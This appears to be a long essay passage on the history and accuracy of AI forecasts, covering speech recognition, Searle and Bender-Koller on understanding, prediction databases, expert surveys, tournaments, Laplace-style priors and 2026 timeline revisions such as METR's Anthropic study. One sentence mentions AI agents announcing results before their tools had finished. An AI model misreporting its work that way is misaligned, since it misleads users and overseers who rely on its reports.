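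Levinson's prediction about the technology held up better than his dates. He argued, against most of the 1993 colloquium, that human-level systems would not closely resemble the existing ones, and he was right. But he expected a revolution in the treatment of meaning to come first, with word recognition following as a by-product. The order was nearly the reverse. Recognisers came close to human accuracy on words while they still had almost no ability to process meaning, and developers later connected them to models that could work out what the speaker wanted.

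### Was Pierce right?

Pierce's claim has two conditions, intelligence and knowledge of the language, and the evidence on them differs. Transcribing speech does not require the first, a native speaker's intelligence. The recognisers of 2016 and 2017 are the best test of this, because they came before large language models. They transcribed calls between strangers about as well as professionals did, but could not have answered even the simplest question about those calls. Whisper, which can't hold a conversation either, did nearly as well as human services on a much wider range of recordings.

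Recognising speech does require a good deal of a native speaker's knowledge of the language. IBM's recogniser became substantially more accurate when the team added neural language models, which captured only which words and letters tend to follow which. Whisper has no separate language model, but its decoder learned the same kind of thing from hundreds of thousands of hours of transcripts. Pierce was right that the sound alone was not enough, but he wrongly assumed that a machine could supply the rest only by thinking as people do. McCarthy was closer to the truth when he wrote in his draft reply that nobody yet knew how far phonetic and grammatical clues would go.

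A defender of Pierce could correctly point out that he was talking about a machine that types *whatever* anyone says, and that no recogniser does this perfectly. But Pierce compared the machine with a native speaker, and native speakers don't do it perfectly either. The defender has a stronger case on rare names and codes, and on material such as chat between relatives, where people were still clearly more accurate when IBM measured it. Correcting some of those errors may well require knowledge of the world.

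Pierce's intuition about understanding was much closer to the truth. Before large language models, a typical voice assistant matched each request to one of a list of prepared commands and filled in slots such as a time or a place. It could set an alarm, but it couldn't act on a remark like "it's freezing in here" unless a programmer had anticipated it. A large language model can infer that the speaker probably wants the heating on or the window shut, because it has learned from text what people do when they are cold. Training on a large part of the written record gave machines something like the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, along with some ability to draw the relevant inference from it when it was needed.

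Transcription turned out not to be AI-complete, since machines did it well years before anyone could plausibly claim that they had general intelligence. It is still unclear whether understanding speech as well as people do is AI-complete. The systems that came closest in 2026 are also the most general, as one would expect if it were. But they still fail in a third of sessions with several speakers, and improvement there might come from better tracking of the conversation rather than from greater intelligence.

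### Responding without understanding

Some philosophers and linguists would object that none of these machines understands anything. John Searle made the best-known version of this argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the symbols, and hands back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so it does not understand either.

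Many critics replied that the person in the room is only part of the system, and that the whole system, rulebook included, may understand Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms to connect its symbols to things. Searle replied that the cameras would only send in more symbols. His critics usually think this assumes the conclusion, since a neuron doesn't understand Chinese either, and nobody infers from this that brains can't.

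Searle's argument has no bearing on when a machine will carry out a spoken request, because he assumed from the start that the machine's answers were perfect. If he is right, a robot could fetch the correct mug every time without understanding anything, and no test of its behaviour would reveal that.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the testable claim that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which they defined as the link between the words and what a speaker intends to communicate. In their story, two people on separate islands send each other messages by an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the line and impersonates one of the people. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make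 a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. When Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its answers were useless.

Later models give sensible advice about bears. One explanation is that the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a large model is trained on many descriptions of bears, sticks and emergencies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text. Bender and Koller can answer that they limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, and allowed that other kinds of training data might supply meaning. Current voice models also learn from sound, from people's ratings of their answers and often from images. The argument therefore survives in principle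 but no longer applies to the machines people talk to.

Bender and Koller's argument gives forecasters a prediction they can test without settling what understanding is. If a machine has learned patterns but not what lies behind them, it should fail more often in situations unlike its training. The agents that announced results before their tools had finished fit this prediction, though people who understand perfectly well also report work they haven't done. Someone forecasting whether a robot will carry out 95 of 100 household requests by 2030 needs to know how common such failures are and how fast they are declining, but doesn't need to answer Searle's question.

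## What the record of AI predictions shows when it is counted

People who distrust forecasts of general AI usually point to a few old ones that failed, such as Simon's and Minsky's, which are famous partly because they were wrong. Since 2012 several researchers have tried to assess the record more systematically, either by collecting every dated prediction they could find or by scoring forecasts on narrower questions that already have answers.

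### Ninety-five dates

The best-known count is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Only 95 of the predictions gave a timeline for human-level AI. That is a small sample compared with the roughly 1,300 public predictions that AI Impacts knew of by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

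Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given for a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. Under these rules, McCarthy's 1977 prediction of "five to 500 years" would become 2229. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can also end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

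The predicted dates varied widely, and differences of fifty years were common. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala took this as weak evidence for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. The usual explanation of the joke is that such a date makes a forecaster's work sound important, but no one can check it until the forecaster's career is over.

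The evidence may be even weaker than they thought, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. If forecasts made around 2005 cluster twenty years ahead, they also cluster around 2025, so we can't tell from them whether forecasters in 1975 or 2035 would also predict a date twenty years away. A proper test asks similar people the same question repeatedly. Moore did this with speech researchers, whose predicted dates moved later for twelve years and then stopped.

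Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of these predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, and some would have done so by chance. AI Impacts also found little support for the law when it compared predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If the law held, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was practically zero (−0.017).

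### The column that did not record expertise

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that 62 "expert" predictions showed almost the same pattern as 33 "non-expert" ones.

Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data did not say who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she explains that they had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority" in that column. The entry seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert.

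Some of the groupings were odd. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, was in the expert group, while the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were not. Kurzweil, Good, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the people actually did.

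| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% for "others" is probably a single prediction. Still, the groups seem to differ, and the claim that experts' predictions resemble everyone else's must be dropped. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues also makes this claim, but it came out before anyone had found the mistake. The new figures show only that experts make different predictions, not that they are more accurate.

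Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction but argued that three other reasons to distrust experts on this subject remained. Experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists' research suggests that forecasting AI is the kind of task they do badly.

Predictions of human-level AI disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong by decades, whenever it arrives. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) points out that this doesn't show the middle of the distribution is wrong. It is also reasonable to doubt the predictions on psychological grounds. Experts do well when they face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has had feedback on a prediction of human-level AI, apart from seeing its date go by. This lack of feedback is a reason to be very uncertain about the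 date, but it isn't a reason to expect a later one.

Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions whose dates had passed, and all 15 were too early. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because until AI arrives, the only predictions that can fail are those that are too early.

Suppose that in 2000 a hundred people each predict a different year from 2001 to 2100, and that AI will arrive in 2050. The group's median is almost exactly right. But anyone who checks in 2025 will find that 25 predictions have come due and all were too early, and may well conclude that the whole group was too optimistic. Nobody will know until 2050 that the half who predicted later years were too pessimistic.

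### Who gets into the collection

The 95 predictions are also not all independent of one another. Muehlhauser found in 2016 that three groups account for about 70% of the collected forecasts: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who know each other, or who answer the same interviewer, are likely to share assumptions.

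Muehlhauser placed the peak of hype about human-level AI in the years 1956 to 1973 and thought later writers had exaggerated even that. His account doesn't fit the common picture of a field that promises thinking machines every decade. Between the 1972 poll that Michie reported and one in 2005, he knew of no expert survey on when human-level AI would arrive, so the record for those 33 years consists of whatever people chose to say in public.

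Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years may write a book about it, while someone who expects it in a hundred will probably write about something else. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why recorded predictions skew early, including one that is the fault of the people who collected them. The original database recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitch Kapor, that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029, but not Kapor's side, that no machine would. In another case, a group had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The database recorded the "within 70 years" answers as several predictions of "70 years" and left out the other answers.

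AI Impacts removed such entries, along with duplicates and survey results, and added some predictions the collectors had missed. This left 65. The six from before 1980 all expected human-level AI within 30 years, which was the median wait for the whole collection. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side of the median, all six would fall on the early side one time in 64. In the 1972 poll, by contrast, 42% of the 67 respondents expected to wait more than 50 years. The original database had counted the entire poll as one prediction.

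AI Impacts estimated the size of the publication effect by comparing seven surveys with public statements by similar people. The survey dates were later in about half the cases, by as much as 23 years, and roughly the same in the others. AI Impacts roughly estimated that the effect moves the median by less than a decade.

Career choice may matter more, because people who think a problem can be solved soon are more likely to work on it. Among statements made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside the field, a group of only six. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of about two decades between the two groups of researchers as a rough upper limit on this bias. It acknowledges that AGI researchers might simply know more about AGI.

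### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

Forecasts on other subjects might show how much to trust predictions made decades ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a good record of forecasts made at least ten years in advance, but found that he could learn little from those that existed.

Vagueness was the most obvious problem. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. A forecast from 1972, that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, was precise. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, and the researchers who tried to score the prediction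 had to guess, because their sources had no figures for that year.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. That 48% hit rate would show good calibration if each prediction had been made with 50% confidence, but serious overconfidence if each had been made with 90%. How good the rate is also depends on how hard the questions were, and Muehlhauser found that few studies compared their forecasters with a simple rule such as extending the current trend. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

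Philip Tetlock's studies of political and economic forecasts avoid most of these problems, but the "long-term" results he had published by 2005 mostly covered three to five years. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody really knew how good long-range forecasts were, which is also a reason to doubt confident claims about how bad they are.

### The milestones of the 2016 survey

Shorter-term forecasts about AI are easier to check. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Besides asking about human-level AI, they asked when each of 32 narrower milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) checked which milestones AI had reached by February 2023. The table gives some of the median answers, in years after 2016.

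| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Read a text aloud better than a person | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Do telephone banking as well as a person | 3 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person | 3 | 7 | 15 | No |
| Write good Python code for simple tasks | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Beat the best people at StarCraft | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
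| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Some verdicts are debatable, and he gave a range of 7 to 15.

He then averaged their Brier scores, the squared gaps between probability and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the survey asked when a laboratory could do something within a year if it tried, he used the probabilities for 5.5 years after 2016, usually rounding them down to the nearest figure the researchers had given. Transcription therefore counted as a 10% forecast. Because it happened, the score was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, close to the maximum of 1.

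The researchers scored 0.21 over all 32 milestones. Levermore calculated that they would have scored worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner (0.29) or 1.5 times later (0.26 or 0.27), so on average they had the pace about right.

The experts were much less successful at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who expected 9 successes out of 32, and so gave every milestone a probability of 28%, would have scored 0.22, practically the same as the experts. Levermore thought the experts had shown some skill, because shuffling their forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31. But he reported only one shuffle, and shuffled forecasts are easier to beat than a forecast of 28% for every milestone.

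Progress beat researchers' expectations in language and programming but fell short in games and robotics. Of the eight milestones given at least a 50% chance, four happened, and the other four were three video-game tasks and folding laundry. Researchers in 2016 had just watched AI win at Go and at many Atari games, which may be why they expected more success in games. Of the 24 milestones that Levermore scored as 10% forecasts, six happened, including transcription, writing code and answering open-ended questions. Rounding down to 10% exaggerates this error somewhat.

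The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey by comparing its median dates with what happened. He found that six milestones came earlier than expected and six came later or were overdue. This impressed him until he looked at a 2022 repeat of the survey, in which nine milestones came earlier than expected and none later. The 2022 respondents gave 2027 as the date when a program would win at poker, though one had already done so in 2019.

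Alexander suspects that many researchers don't calculate a date but say "about six years" for any problem that sounds hard but manageable, whatever year it is. If AI then solves the problem in 2023, the people who said this in 2016 look much better than the people who said it in 2022. If he is right, the good score of the 2016 survey was partly luck. The median milestone date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. That is halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years, as it would if researchers always gave the same number of years.

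### Tournaments and yearly scorecards

In a forecasting tournament, the questions are precise and the organisers plan from the start to check the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament on AI progress with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the combined forecasts had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of the combined forecasts did better than a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. On average, though, they did only slightly better than that forecast, and much worse than Metaculus usually does on numerical questions.

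A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
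| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse, perhaps because they are cautious about predicting rapid change, which makes them more accurate on most subjects. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 answered questions, which also covered energy and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The researchers also found no relation between accuracy on these questions and opinions about long-term risks, so the scores do not show whose view of the distant future deserves more trust.

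Forecasts for 2025 were better. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The leading companies' total revenue was about twice what respondents expected.

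The same group, AI Futures Project, has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario had a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Those errors are small for a forecast that many readers considered wild, though the predictions were for only a few months ahead.

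By May 2026, AI was already close to what forecasters expected for the end of that year. In a survey that opened on 20 April, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May.

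### "They were wrong before, so they are wrong now"

The inference is partly right. If people have often said that AI was near when it wasn't, hearing them say so again should not change anyone's mind very much, and we can calculate how much with Bayes' theorem.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI is near. Suppose also that experts say "soon" with probability 0.9 when it really is near and with probability 0.5 when it is far away. After they say "soon", the chance that it is near is:

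(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.09 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 17%

The experts' warning raises the probability only slightly, from 10% to 17%. If experts said "soon" just as often when AI was far away as when it was near, the probability would stay at 10%. The warning would lower the probability only if they said "soon" less often when AI was near, and hardly anyone believes that. So a bad record can make a forecast worthless, but it doesn't turn the forecast into evidence for the opposite.

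The weak point of the example is the false-alarm rate of 0.5, which I chose for illustration. The historical record suggests that it may be too high. Only 27% of the specialists in the 1972 poll expected human-level machines within 20 years, and for decades afterwards few experts discussed them as a medium-term prospect. With a false-alarm rate of 0.25, the same warning would raise the probability from 10% to 29%.

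The calculation also gives every prediction of "soon" the same weight, whatever the reasons behind it. Simon argued from a few programs that proved theorems and played checkers. Someone who argues from a machine that can do a day's programming work has different evidence. That evidence might be better or worse, but nobody can judge it by counting Simon's mistakes. Agreement among many experts may add less support than it seems to, since they read the same papers and talk to each other.

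The people who gave dates in the 1960s are not the people giving them now. The closest thing to a record for current researchers is the scoring of milestone forecasts and tournaments, where the errors since 2022 have mostly come from underestimating how fast AI would progress.

### Seventy years without success

A different way to use the past is to ignore what people said and count only the years. AI research began at Dartmouth in 1956, and by a strict definition it had gone 70 years by 2026 without producing general intelligence. Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, turns such a record into a forecast. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is:

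m ÷ (n + m + 1)

For the next 20 years, this gives 20 ÷ (70 + 20 + 1) = 20/91, or about 22%.

The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. If that year fails too, the chance falls to 1/73. The chance of 20 more failures in a row is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91, which simplifies to 71/91, or 78%.

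Even this bare count gives a substantial chance of general AI within 20 years, 22%, so it doesn't support the view that AI must be far off because it has always failed to arrive. But the rule has a serious flaw. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of general AI in the first year and 91% within ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon was.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, kept the structure of the rule but changed its starting point, the chance of success in the first year. He judged that this chance should have been between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, based on other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and on inventions that had transformed work and society. In a reply to readers under Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he added that even some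 of the quickest dramatic advances he could list had taken more than 50 years on average, and that his list left out the projects that failed.

With Davidson's preferred setting and a first-year chance of 1/X, the formula becomes m ÷ (n + m + X − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. The table applies the formula to two 20-year periods, one starting in 1956 and the other at the end of 2026.

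| Chance in the first year | Next 20 years, as seen in 1956 | Next 20 years, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 95% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's central value) | 6% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly discourage someone who expected success at once, but should barely affect someone who always thought the problem would take centuries. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast must come mainly from how hard the problem seemed at the start, and that the failures are weak evidence for it.

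Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort. AI research has far more people and computing power now than in 1970, so a recent year should count for more trials than an early one. When Davidson counted researchers' time instead of calendar years, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%, and when he counted computing power, it rose to 15%. He combined these versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Laplace's rule gave 20% for the same period.

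Davidson meant the figure as a starting point, so it leaves out everything people have learned about how AI works and what it can do. Using that knowledge seems to improve forecasts, at least in the short run. Alexander cites an analysis of 56 yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, in which the site's forecasts did much better than Laplace's rule, though by a smaller margin than on other subjects.

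### Predictions that something was impossible or remote

Optimists also have a list of old mistakes, by experts who said that some technology would never work. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the 247, which held ten people. They give no source, and the story may not be true. Lists like this also leave out the experts who were right, such as the physicists who have long said that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine.

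Better-documented cases show experts both underestimating and overestimating technology. In the 2022 tournament, the experts who thought an olympiad gold medal for AI so unlikely belonged to a group that was too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual amount. A forecaster who assumed that experts always underestimate technology would have done badly on both questions.

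Forecasts of distant dates can shift by decades within a few years, as they did for mathematics. In a 2016 survey of researchers, the median forecasts were that AI would prove theorems fit for the best journals by 2066 and match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, by 2051. Alexander reports that the medians in the 2022 survey were 2037 and 2027. Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012 that people can predict "grind", meaning steady work with known methods, much better than insight, and they took their examples of insight from mathematics. A forecast that a problem requiring insight is fifty years from being solved may reflect little more than the forecaster not yet seeing how anyone would solve it.

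## Forecasts of general AI from 2022 to December 2026

In the 2022 survey, researchers moved their dates for mathematics much earlier, but they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and when the survey team asked again in the autumn of 2023, the HLMI date had moved to 2047. According to Sarma and colleagues, the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

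Other kinds of forecast also moved earlier. The median date for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates from the human brain how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and then when someone could afford it. In 2020 it gave a median of about 2050, and with newer data on computing and algorithms it gives about 2030. Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence, but these methods aren't very independent, since survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all saw the same new products and could read one another's forecasts.

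### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

HLMI and full automation are nearly the same event. HLMI covers every task and full automation covers every occupation, but occupations consist of tasks, so machines that achieve HLMI should also achieve full automation. Yet the two medians are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the questionnaire covered only feasibility. The gap must come mostly from how people react to the wording, and the two dates can't both be good estimates. Smaller wording changes within a single definition moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

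Other current forecasts use definitions that differ much more. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Their definition leaves out physical work.

| Event | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
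| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI passes a set of concrete tests | Metaculus users, early 2026 | Median of about 2033 |
| AI matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Google DeepMind researchers, 2025 | Plausible by 2030 |
| AI alone is worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |

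Someone could accept the last row and still doubt that any machine will load a dishwasher reliably by 2040.

Forecasters may also be predicting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it visibly affects the economy. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

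### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its forecasts in public. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a move to later dates at the end of 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed them in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made them much earlier in November.

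| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has AI overtaking human researchers in 2027, though its authors' own central dates were later |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says "around 2030"; the group's model gives 2034 for superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
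| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is likely; 35 to 65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 |

The rows measure different things. An automated coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher refer to the event in the last row of the previous table and assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

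The group's dates have moved in both directions, which counts in its favour. When a forecaster's dates always move the same way, as the speech researchers' did from 1997 to 2009, anyone can predict the next revision, and the forecaster should already have made it. But the group moved its date by a year or more within three months, so the August forecast, at least, was too confident.

The November change rested mainly on a study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, sent researchers to examine the company's internal data for 11 weeks. The main finding, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the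 earlier rate. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Simple extrapolations from the new figure put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median arrival date was February 2027, but it was later when they also required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026.

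The dates are so sensitive because faster research would produce better AI, which would speed up research again. As an illustration, suppose research speed doubles whenever AI advances by as much as it used to in k years. Starting from 1.7 times the old speed, the speed becomes infinite after this long:

years = k ÷ (1.7 × ln 2)

If k is 1, that takes about 10 months, until September 2027. If k is 4, it takes about three years and five months, until the spring of 2030. Research can't become infinitely fast, because experiments need time and computing power, but the example shows how much the date depends on k, which nobody knows well.

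METR's evidence is hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reservations that METR stated. The index of progress covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs did seem to explain much of it, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

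Not everyone moved as far as the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) calls his view an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect the extreme ones in a few years.

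Before the report, well-informed people had mostly expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### METR's time horizons

METR is better known for a chart of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve of this form to the results:

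P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model often takes much less.

A model with a long horizon can still fail often. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours will complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99% of tasks that take 16 minutes.

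The first version of the study, which appeared in March 2025, used 170 tasks and 13 models released since 2019, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). GPT-2, from 2019, completed no task that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and METR projected that it would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

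Progress has been much faster since then. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. If the seven-month trend had continued from March 2025, the horizon would have been about seven hours. At the new rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 167 in less than ten months, by around September 2027.

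Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it examined. One of the three was METR's horizon, so this is partly the same evidence.

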